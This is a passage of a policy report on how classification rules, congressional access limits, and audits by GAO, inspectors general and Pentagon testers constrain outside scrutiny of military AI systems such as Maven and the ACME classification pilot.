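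Classification guides should settle the engineer's doubts, but many don't. In fiscal 2024, the oversight office reviewed nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found faults in eight. Three of those gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the user.

Reformers mostly want Congress to change the incentives. Harper proposes a statutory definition of damage to national security, financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewards for employees who successfully challenge a marking. She would also make each agency spend the equivalent of 10% of its classification costs on declassification. But by 2016, the government had fully carried out only three of the 16 recommendations that a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made in 1997.

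Faster declassification of old records would do little for scrutiny of AI. The initial decision to classify matters far more, because the software changes every few months and "automatic" declassification comes only after 25 years. A test report written in 2026 would come due in 2051, and agencies usually insist on reviewing records before releasing them. The Pentagon alone has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If reviewers in all 1,384 of the federal government's full-time declassification positions worked on it, each would have about 100,000 pages to read.

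### What secrecy costs an AI program

Several military programs may use the same AI model, so a fault in it could affect all of them. If engineers in a special access program find the fault, they may not be allowed to warn the other programs. No public example of this exists, though evidence of one would probably be secret too. Minab is a partial parallel, because the analyst's note about the school never reached the targeting database.

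Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking accuracy claims. Stanley's comparison is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 2024 figures, in which analysts did far better than Maven. The software may have improved enormously, or he may have been describing an easier task. Legislators can't tell which without knowing the test conditions.

Secrecy also deprives the military of outside help. When a company releases an AI model to the public, thousands of strangers try things its own testers never thought of. A secret detector may not be tested as inventively until an enemy tries to defeat it. But publishing a flaw is most useful when the developer can fix it quickly. A detector that fails in snow may need a winter's worth of new images, and an enemy could exploit the weakness in the meantime. This is a reason to let more experts examine the system privately rather than post its failures online.

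Defenders of secrecy can reply that the Pentagon already has people who can test these systems. Its operational test office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its cleared staff can measure the error rate in snow without telling the enemy. This is a good argument for keeping exact failure conditions secret. It is weaker for accuracy claims, because the public has to trust the testers' work, and the Pentagon has made that harder by removing public weapons-test reports. The argument also holds only if someone orders the tests and acts on the results.

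### The October 2026 pilot

The Pentagon's leaders agree that the system works badly. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program that will use AI to help manage classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for "incorrect classifications" that slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". He calls for a small deployment of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. By November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) had described a rollout.

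The main aim is to move information faster inside the military. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* summarizes the Air Force's August notice asking vendors for a tool to support joint command and control, because manual classification slows data sharing. Feinberg also mentions the public, writing that the old procedures delay the release of critical information and erode trust. The Pentagon has wanted similar software since at least 2018, when Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* described a request for a program that would help set a document's classification level and automatically redact it for readers with limited access.

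Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human misclassification. He also sees risks that the software could make its own mistakes faster, that allies with weaker cybersecurity could receive more secrets, and that quicker declassification could give an adversary more details to piece together. At the government's 2017 volume of 49 million derivative classification decisions, a 1% error rate would mean 490,000 mistakes a year, though human classifiers may well do worse.

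ACME's training examples could be another weakness. If developers train it on past markings, it will learn the habits that Goitein described, and testing it against those markings will reward overclassification. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. Since only authorized officials can make original classification decisions, ACME can only recommend them. As with Maven's targets, much will depend on whether the person approving the recommendation really checks it.

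### What could be public

A workable test for keeping a fact secret is whether an enemy could use it to decide what to do differently, such as when to move, where to hide or which decoy to build. Such facts need protection for as long as the weakness they reveal lasts. Facts that mainly show whether a system works, and whether anyone checked, could usually be released in summary. The table applies this test to a system whose existence is already public, such as Maven.

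| Fact | Value to an enemy | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in snow | High: shows when to move | Whether the system met its minimum standard in every condition approved for use |
| Overall error rate | Low alone, higher in combination | A range, such as "under 10%", and a definition of an error |
| Existence of a completed test | Very low | The date, who ran it, and whether the tested version is the one in use |
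| Training images | High: reveal sensors and gaps in coverage | Broad types of data |
| A failure that killed civilians | Varies with the cause | Whether software recommended the target, and whether a person checked it |

The summary in the first row would reveal a problem that an average hides. If testers reported that the detector had missed its minimum standard in at least one approved condition, Congress would know to ask which one. An enemy would learn only that the system has a weakness somewhere, which it probably assumes already.

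Officials would still have to check each release against what is already public, and sometimes the mosaic argument would justify withholding even a summary. But it is hard to see how that argument would apply to the school at Minab. The military has already destroyed the building, and officials could answer yes or no to whether Maven recommended it as a target without releasing a log, an image or an error rate.

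## What can Congress learn about classified AI programs?

The Pentagon could tell Congress in private whether Maven recommended the school at Minab as a target, even if it never tells the public. Members of Congress can receive classified information, and the law entitles a few of them to learn about the military's most restricted programs. But in March 2026, early in the Iran war, the Republican chairman and the top Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee both said they lacked details of how the military was using AI in the conflict.

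### Who may see what

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to receive classified information, because by long custom holding office makes them eligible for it. House members, but not senators, must swear once in each two-year Congress that they will not disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow.

The rules for staff are much stricter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Aides need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Each House member may have two cleared aides on their personal staff, but neither may see "sensitive compartmented information", a category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Senators also get two, plus a third if they sit on Armed Services or certain other committees. Each committee's chair decides which of its staff jobs require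 a clearance, so the majority party largely controls how many cleared experts the committee employs.

Congress receives most classified information through a few committees. The armed services committees write the annual defense authorization act and oversee military operations. Any House member may ask to see the classified material that the House Armed Services Committee holds. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, and the House Intelligence Committee has stricter rules on access. Its chair, after consulting the top minority member, may refuse a colleague's request or offer only a briefing. The committee's rules also cover whether the visitor may take notes or bring a cleared aide. Maven could fall under either the armed services or the intelligence committees, because the military uses it in combat but The New York Times describes it as the system of an intelligence agency,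 the NGA.

The appropriations committees and their defense subcommittees decide how much money each program gets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, gives a total of nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Much of the detail behind such totals is in classified annexes. For example, the contents list of an intelligence bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) includes a "Classified schedule of authorizations". The heading is public, but the amounts are in a separate document that members ordinarily read in a secure room. An annex can show that an AI program's budget has doubled, but it does not necessarily show whether the software works.

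Suppose a representative on none of these committees wants to read Maven's logs for the Minab strike. She takes the oath and asks House Armed Services for them. If the committee never got the logs from the Pentagon, its generous rule does not help her. If it has them and they include compartmented satellite intelligence, the one aide in her office who understands machine learning cannot read them with her.

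Congress imposed some of these limits on itself. Golan Rodgers, a former House subcommittee chief of staff, argued in a memo for the nonproliferation policy group NPEC that Congress has "shackled" its own oversight by restricting what members and staff can see. He wants every member to have at least one personal aide with the necessary access.

### Special access programs

Under section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate.

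Section 119 also calls for two annual reports. One, due each March, briefly describes every program and gives its cost and milestones. The other, due each February, justifies the new programs. But an editorial note in the Code lists both reports as ending on December 31, 2021, under an earlier law that cut back the Pentagon's reporting duties. The committees may still get the same information by asking for it, but the Pentagon's remaining duty is to announce each program as it starts, without a regular overview of them all.

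The defense secretary may leave information out of a section 119 report if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reason for withholding it, to the chair and top minority member of each defense committee. Programs handled this way are called "waived". The statute counts the two defense appropriations subcommittees as separate committees, so at most 12 of the 535 voting members of Congress are entitled to the withheld details. Outsiders do not know whether any AI program is waived.

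A newer provision, section 119a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, looks much stronger. Since December 2021, it has barred the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs in their jurisdiction, including special access programs. A committee could cite this to demand Maven's records, but the Pentagon might answer that a ban on limiting access does not require it to hand over every log. The provision sets no penalty, and it protects committees rather than individual members.

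### Covert action and military operations

Congress gets earlier and fuller notice of covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee. For other very sensitive intelligence activities, officials sometimes inform only the four intelligence committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners".

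The covert action law excludes traditional military activities, which have their own rules. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours after sending forces into hostilities. A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 48 hours after certain operations to kill or capture people outside declared war zones. These notices concern where American forces fought and on what authority, and they do not have to include which software helped choose a target.

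The president must sign a finding for the CIA to secretly arm a rebel group. But no comparable law required the president to approve the military's first use of a large language model to help plan a major war, or required anyone to notify Congress about it.

### Reporting duties for AI and autonomy

Congress has added a few duties specific to autonomous weapons. They build on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before the military fields them. The deputy defense secretary may waive this review for an "urgent military need".

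The table shows the three duties in force in early December 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text of the newest one under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

| Provision | When it applies | What the defense committees receive |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | Whenever the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09 | A description of the change and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
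| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | Every year through 2029 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act | Whenever an official issues a waiver under the directive | The rationale, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration, within 30 days |

Section 1061 also requires the annual report to cover legal reviews of the weapons. Waiver notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so members should be able to discuss at least part of them openly. But nobody has to publish the notices, and the Pentagon has 30 days to send them. It could waive the review on the first day of a bombing campaign and finish the campaign before it had to tell Congress.

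These duties also do not cover most of the AI now in use. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Because people approve Maven's targets, the Pentagon could add a new language model to the system without a waiver or a notice.

The defense act for fiscal 2027 could change this. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with much broader rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, let operators intervene, and have fail-safes. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not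 for choosing nuclear targets.

Most of this language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The records and the repository matter most to overseers because they could provide the kind of evidence still missing on Minab.

The draft was still far from becoming law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final compromise on December 8 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The compromise bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot program on automated data security for AI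 systems (section 234) and a provision on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports (section 212). Negotiators often drop or weaken committee language, so the June rules are best treated as a proposal unless they appear in the signed act.

### What the committee leaders said they knew

For *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, the Washington news outlet NOTUS asked senior members of the House Armed Services Committee about AI in the Iran war. Mike Rogers, the chairman, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said. "My plate is full already. I'm not looking for detail like that."

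Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, also thought that Congress knew too little, but he wanted to know more and said he would push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was confident that a human always decides whether to use a weapon. He may have been better informed than his chairman, or he may have been describing policy rather than practice.

The interviews took place early in the war, and officials may have briefed all three men since. But Rogers and Smith are among the 12 or fewer legislators entitled to the details of waived programs, so if they did not know how the military was using its best-known AI system, legal restrictions were probably not the reason. Smith seems not to have received the information, and Rogers said he was not looking for it.

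The shortage of expertise that Deeks describes makes this worse. A committee could be reassured by a target detector's low average error rate if nobody on its staff knows to ask for a breakdown. A few engineers with the right clearances might help with that, but broader legal access would not help much.

On February 26, two days before the war began, Common Cause (2026) and two other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of five committees about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They asked for testimony from Hegseth and regular reports on the AI deployed in classified systems and the usage policies that govern it. Their letter misstates the current standard. It says that Directive 3000.09 requires "meaningful human control", but the directive's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service says does not require manual control of the weapon.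 Legislators who ask whether the Pentagon is following the directive may therefore get a truthful yes and learn little about how closely anyone checked a target.

### When a member thinks a secret should be public

A member who learns something important may still be unable to discuss it. She can ask the Pentagon or the State Department to reconsider the classification, but if the department refuses or does not respond, she cannot appeal. GAO reported this in April 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Others who challenge a classification can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of executive branch officials that can overrule an agency. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to appeal in 2020 in a dispute over war powers secrecy but was refused.

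Members of Congress may be unable to appeal classification decisions because the White House's 2009 order allows challenges only from "authorized holders", whom an agency must first approve. By custom, members get access to classified information through their office, without agency vetting.

Murphy and Senator Ron Wyden tried to fix this with the U.S. Senate's *Transparency in Classification Act of 2021* (2021). The bill would have treated members as eligible to see the disputed material. A member on a committee that oversees the agency could have asked it for a fast review, then gone to the panel if the agency did not reply within five business days or decide within ten. If the panel ruled for the member, it would have published the material two days later unless the president overruled it. The public would have learned of any such overruling. Congress did not pass the bill.

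An appeal would have helped little unless the panel worked faster. The panel decided only four appeals between September 2020 and March 2021, when the pandemic had slowed its work and more than 1,000 were waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than a century.

Challenges within the Pentagon are also very unevenly distributed. Of 633 formal challenges in fiscal 2016, Pacific Command made 496 and the Missile Defense Agency 126, leaving 11 for the rest of the department. FAS suggests that most of the department was unaware of the procedure or discouraged its use, though nearly everyone else may simply have thought their secrets were properly marked.

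### The remaining levers

Congress's strongest tool is its control over funding. It can refuse to fund a program or make the funds conditional on receiving certain records, as the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do with Hegseth's travel budget after Minab. This works best when the money matters to the Pentagon but the war effort doesn't depend on it, since few members would cut off funding for Maven while troops were relying on it.

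A single senator can place a "hold" on nominations, which forces the Senate to spend scarce floor time on each one. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, used holds to delay more than 400 military promotions during 2023 to protest the Pentagon's abortion policy. He dropped most of them that December, with the policy unchanged. A senator could use the same tactic to demand AI records, but colleagues would soon blame her for the delays.

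Committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. A subpoena usually needs the approval of the chair or a majority of the committee, so the president's own party can often block it. If an official refuses to comply, the committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, though the department may decline, or the committee can sue, which can take years. Asking GAO for an audit or listening to whistleblowers is easier, but the same secrecy may limit what either can reveal.

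Finally, a member can reveal classified information. The Constitution's speech or debate clause protects members from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say as part of their legislative work. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed thousands of pages in its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him. But the clause does not stop the House or Senate from punishing its own members, and officials may stop sharing secrets with a committee that reveals them. The Senate intelligence committee can also vote formally to release classified information it holds, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides.

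The November 2026 elections can change who holds these powers. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, any bill that hasn't become law will have expired, including the separate bills on military AI that several Democrats introduced in the spring. A party that takes over a chamber gains its committee chairmanships, which let it call hearings, pursue subpoenas and decide which staff jobs need clearances. President Trump can veto new reporting rules, so a majority opposed to him might get more from chairmanships and funding bills than from a separate law on AI.

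### Should AI have its own version of the covert action law?

In Just Security, Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. She does not set out its terms there, but such a statute might require a senior official to sign a document stating a high-risk system's purpose, legal basis and test results, and to send it to the relevant committees before the military used the system. A major change, such as a new language model in Maven, would require a new document.

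The signature might do more good than the notice to Congress, because an official who must personally vouch for a target detector has a reason to ask how often it fails in cities, even if nobody in Congress reads the document.

But covert action is an imperfect model for software. The president approves each covert operation separately, whereas developers may update an AI system every few weeks and thousands of people may use it. If every update required a finding, the committees would receive more than they could review and officials would sign without reading. If only major changes required one, the Pentagon would have a strong incentive to call its changes minor. It might also argue that Maven is not high-risk because humans approve its targets. Those who prioritize speed would add that troops under attack cannot wait for paperwork, though an emergency exception with notice soon afterward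 would mostly meet that concern. Copying the Gang of Eight exception would be more dangerous, since it could leave oversight of the most important systems to a few overworked leaders.

If Congress cannot agree on a framework, Deeks proposes that it at least require reports on national security AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations and surveillance. This seems the most practical of her ideas. Congress could extend section 1066, which covers lethal autonomous weapons, to software that nominates or ranks targets, and ask for error rates under different conditions and a list of serious failures. The Pentagon would object that spies could steal the report and learn the systems' weaknesses. A classified annex would reduce that risk, as it does for other sensitive reports.

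Deeks also suggests a joint committee on AI, with members from both chambers, a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. This would address the shortage of expertise, since a dozen engineers who stayed for years could learn what to ask for and notice when an answer had changed. The difficulty is that the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees would have to share their secrets and some of their influence. The Pentagon could ignore the new committee if it had no power over budgets or legislation.

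The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, is a precedent for a congressional committee on AI. It could write legislation and had unusually good access to nuclear secrets. Critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee on AI could develop the same problem if most of its members wanted the military to buy more AI. A small technical staff, cleared for compartmented information and available to both parties on the existing committees, would be cheaper and less likely to cause a fight over jurisdiction, though it would still need a chairman who wanted the answers.

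## What do auditors, inspectors general and weapons testers see?

Congress leaves most of the detailed checking of military programs to professional reviewers. GAO is outside the Pentagon, while the inspector general and the operational test office (formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) are inside it. The inspector general has some legal protection from the department's leaders. All three employ people with security clearances, so they can see far more than the public can.

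| Reviewer | Access to secrets | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | A legal right to Pentagon records, with long waits for some of the most sensitive | Works for Congress, so the defense secretary cannot cancel an audit | Publishes unclassified reports, but cannot declassify anything |
| Inspector general | Wide, unless the defense secretary forbids it on security grounds | The president can fire the inspector general, and the secretary can halt some investigations | Publishes unclassified reports, and the titles of some classified ones |
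| Operational test office | Test plans, test data and the tests themselves | Part of the Pentagon, whose leaders control its staffing | Must write an unclassified annual report, which the Pentagon put behind a government access card in 2026 |

### The secretary's power over the inspector general

When Congress created the Pentagon's inspector general in 1982, it put the office under the defense secretary's control for the most sensitive subjects. According to *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*, a GAO review, the heads of six agencies can stop their inspectors general from carrying out or completing an investigation.

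Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General of the Department of Defense*, lets the secretary of defense block some of the inspector general's inquiries. It applies to audits, investigations and subpoenas that require information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may forbid the inspector general to start or finish such an inquiry, or to see the information, if he decides national security requires it. Maven's logs from the Minab strike would probably count as intelligence, so Hegseth could use this power to keep the inspector general from reading them.

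There is a reasonable case for letting the secretary block an inquiry, since an investigator who interviews the planners of a raid a week beforehand could expose it. But the law sets no time limit, so the secretary can also block an inquiry into an operation that ended long ago.

If the secretary blocks an audit or investigation, the inspector general must tell the armed services committees and the main oversight committees of both chambers within 30 days. The secretary then has another 30 days to send them his reasons. Nobody has to publish either statement. The committees cannot overrule the secretary under this law, but they could ask GAO to examine the same subject.

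The inspector general can also subpoena testimony from people who are not federal employees, including engineers at Palantir. This power would be very useful in an inquiry into AI.

The president can fire an inspector general. On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the removals unlawful in a case brought by eight of the inspectors general. She declined to reinstate them because Trump could give notice and remove them again.

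The Pentagon office kept publishing criticism of the department after Storch left, including an August 2025 audit of how slowly officials had given secret records to GAO. The removals may have made the office's leaders more careful about what they investigate, but outsiders can't tell because they don't see which investigations the office decided not to open.

### The 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office

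Two months before Storch's removal, his office published the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DODIG-2025-039, 2024). The evaluators had planned to examine how the Pentagon's AI office wrote policy and how it bought and developed AI. They found the policy work so far behind that they examined only that, and said they would consider evaluating the products later.

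The policy work was late. The deputy defense secretary had wanted a charter for the AI office by June 1, 2022, and two years later it was still a draft. More than 60 official documents still belonged to the four organizations that had merged to form the office, and the draft policies would cancel or absorb only six of them. The AI office and the Pentagon's chief information officer could not agree on what "digital infrastructure" meant, so it was unclear who was responsible for some of the systems AI runs on.

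The public version of the report redacts email addresses and other contact details but leaves the findings intact. Even the unredacted version lacks evidence about the AI itself, such as Maven's error rates, because the evaluators did not examine any AI products.

Inspectors general sometimes publish the title of a classified report. Outsiders learn little from the title beyond the report's existence, but they can then request the report. In April 2016, for example, the DoD Inspector General listed *Evaluation of Section 1208 of the National Defense Authorization Act (Classified)* (2016). The office has since declassified the report and put it in its online reading room.

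### How long GAO waits for secret records

Federal law entitles GAO to Pentagon records within a "reasonable time". If officials take too long, GAO's head, the comptroller general, can write formally to the defense secretary, who has 20 days to respond. GAO can eventually sue, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

GAO does not need any of this in most audits. It told the DoD Inspector General that it had carried out 741 reviews of the Pentagon between October 2021 and August 2024, and cited significant delays in only five (*Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests*, 2025). The inspector general's auditors examined three of those five, which concerned nuclear forces, compliance with the law of war, and new Army and Marine Corps units. Officials had taken 10 to 23 months to hand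 over the sensitive records.

Five out of 741 is less than 1%, but the delays involved classified documents and operation plans, the kinds of records an audit of Maven's use in combat would need. If GAO had opened an audit of the Minab strike the next day and met the same delays, it would have received the records between the end of 2026 and early 2028. Developers might have replaced the software several times by then.

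The DoD Inspector General mostly blamed poor procedure. Operation plans need approval from several levels of the department, ending with the office of the under secretary for policy, and GAO could not see where its requests had stalled. The Inspector General recommended that the under secretary write down the steps, but he did not respond to the draft report. GAO also did little to press its requests. It never sent the formal letter in any of the three cases, perhaps because it prefers to protect a working relationship that its officials describe as positive.

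GAO does not decide what is secret, so it asks the agency it has audited to check a draft for classified information. If the findings depend on secrets, GAO can issue a classified report to readers with clearances, sometimes alongside a public version without the secrets. The Pentagon therefore has a large say in what the public learns from audits of it. Of the three delayed reviews, the one on the law of war produced a public report and the other two produced classified ones, whose numbers end in "C". The title of the classified nuclear report still includes GAO's advice that the Pentagon quickly set a time frame for deciding how to respond to growing threats.

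Secrecy also affects which programs GAO picks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Auditors found candidates at the civilian agencies mainly in public inventories and news reports. The Pentagon is exempt from publishing an inventory, and for its four cases the auditors worked with officials to review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Outsiders can use the public inventories to judge whether the civilian cases were typical, but they cannot check the Pentagon cases against the classified list.

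None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms secured rights to data or required proper testing. If one military program learns too late that its contract gives it no right to a vendor's test data, the next program may well sign a contract with the same omission.

### GAO's survey of ten military AI systems

The broadest recent audit of military AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated October 14, 2026. It is about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, turned them into six "tenets" in 2021, and in 2022 divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks.

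GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI system, or "use case". Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the audit, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, DIA, NGA, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

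- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
- Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and six said they had.

A requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do. Contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them, so a principle left out of them is easy to forget. The answers about monitoring are also worrying, because a detector that works well in one place can do much worse when the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes, and nobody will notice without monitoring.

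GAO's survey supports the headline of NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), but it can't be used to estimate how often the guidelines go unfollowed. GAO examined ten AI use cases and found the problem in four. Pentagon officials had counted 378 use cases by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO looked at fewer than 3% of them. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, the 95% confidence interval for the rate across the department would run from about 12% to 74%. GAO does not treat the ten as a representative sample and warns against generalizing from them.

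The survey is also a poor guide to how well the systems work. Officials answered questions about their own programs, and one who says a system will have monitoring may be describing a plan. A system could match every tenet on paper and still mistake buses for launchers. One that matched none might perform very well, perhaps because its requirements predated the tenets or expressed the same ideas in other words.

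Bot Mutiny reports two survey comments about secrecy. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marines' comment suggests that engineers working on the most sensitive systems may have the least help checking them. These engineers already have clearances, so the remedy is to put the tools on their network.

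The Pentagon's internal overseers were thinly staffed as well. Its Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks.

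The division's job also includes speeding up the adoption of AI by building trust in it, so it partly promotes the systems it assesses. In August 2025 the deputy defense secretary made its parent, the AI office, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters said the move would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

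GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. However, GAO cannot order the department to carry out its recommendations, and Bot Mutiny notes that earlier ones on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May 2026.

### The operational test office

GAO and the inspector general do not normally test a detector on a thousand images to see what it gets wrong. The operational test office comes closest. For the programs it oversees, it reviews the test plans, watches the tests and analyzes the data. If anyone independent of the program office knows how a military AI system performs in snow, for example, it is probably someone in the test office.

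Congress created the office in 1983, after the military had given troops inadequately tested weapons. The best-known example is the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the office must report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective. This schedule suits tanks better than software, because a tank's design is mostly settled by full production, while Maven has no production stage and an update can quickly change its error rates. The Pentagon had started to adapt by December 2024, when it issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

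Five months later, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office to save money. Defense News reports that it lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight, reports that it lost more than half its staff. The staff figures may differ because one includes contractors. The cuts were expected to save about $300 million, or 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later proposed to spend in 2027.

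The office responded by cutting the number of programs it oversees by 39%, from 251 to 152, a much smaller reduction than the one in staff. If the 74% figure is right, each remaining employee has more than twice as many programs to cover as before, with about a third as much money for each program. The armed services still have their own testers, who may test programs that drop off the list, but they work for the service that wants the weapon. In June 2026 GAO warned that the Pentagon's push to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to catch problems before the weapons reach troops.

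### The withdrawn test reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. Readers now need a common access card, the identity card that the Pentagon issues to service members, civilian employees and some contractors. The Pentagon described this as a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. According to Defense News, an official told Federal News Network that the office acted because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

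This is the mosaic argument again, but AI makes it somewhat stronger. An analyst used to need weeks to find every mention of a radar's failures in 25 years of reports, and a language model can do it in minutes. A small militia might now learn things it never had the analysts to look for. The argument is weaker for China or Russia, which have plenty of analysts and have had up to 25 years to download the reports.

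The new rule was also poorly executed. According to POGO, which has since posted its own copies, anyone with the old addresses could still open the files on the same website as of August 17. More than two million people probably have an access card, so the rule is better at keeping out journalists than spies. The Pentagon already had a way to protect sensitive findings. Since early 2022 the office had put them in a separate edition marked as controlled unclassified information and left them out of the public one.

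POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law, because one statute requires an unclassified annual report with no controls on its distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must send to Congress. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was "suspicious" for the Pentagon to gut the test office before proposing a huge increase in spending. He also said that Congress would have much less information without the reports. Congress still receives them, so that criticism applies better to the staff cuts. Voters and outside experts lose the most from the card rule, because they can no longer easily check what Congress knew when it funded a weapon.

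Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in August and asked for answers by the 26th. A provision on these reports in the compromise defense bill may settle the matter. POGO's archive also has the office's old oversight lists, so anyone can look up which programs the office was watching in a given year and which it later dropped.

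## What can records requests and lawsuits obtain?

Anyone can ask the Pentagon for records about the Maven Smart System, without having a clearance or giving a reason. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions, and requesters can sue if an agency refuses. Requesters have used the law to obtain a memo on the legality of killing an American by drone, military investigations of civilian deaths and, in 2026, Pentagon contracts with AI companies. They have had much less success finding out how well military software works.

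### Asking for Maven's test results

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Maven's detectors fail in cities. She has to describe the records well enough for an employee to find them, so a request for "everything about Maven" would probably be unsuccessful. She might instead ask for the final test reports since 2024 on Maven's computer-vision models, including any tables of errors by terrain. Several parts of the Pentagon handle their own requests, and she may not know which one holds the reports, so she could write to the operational test office, the AI office and the NGA.

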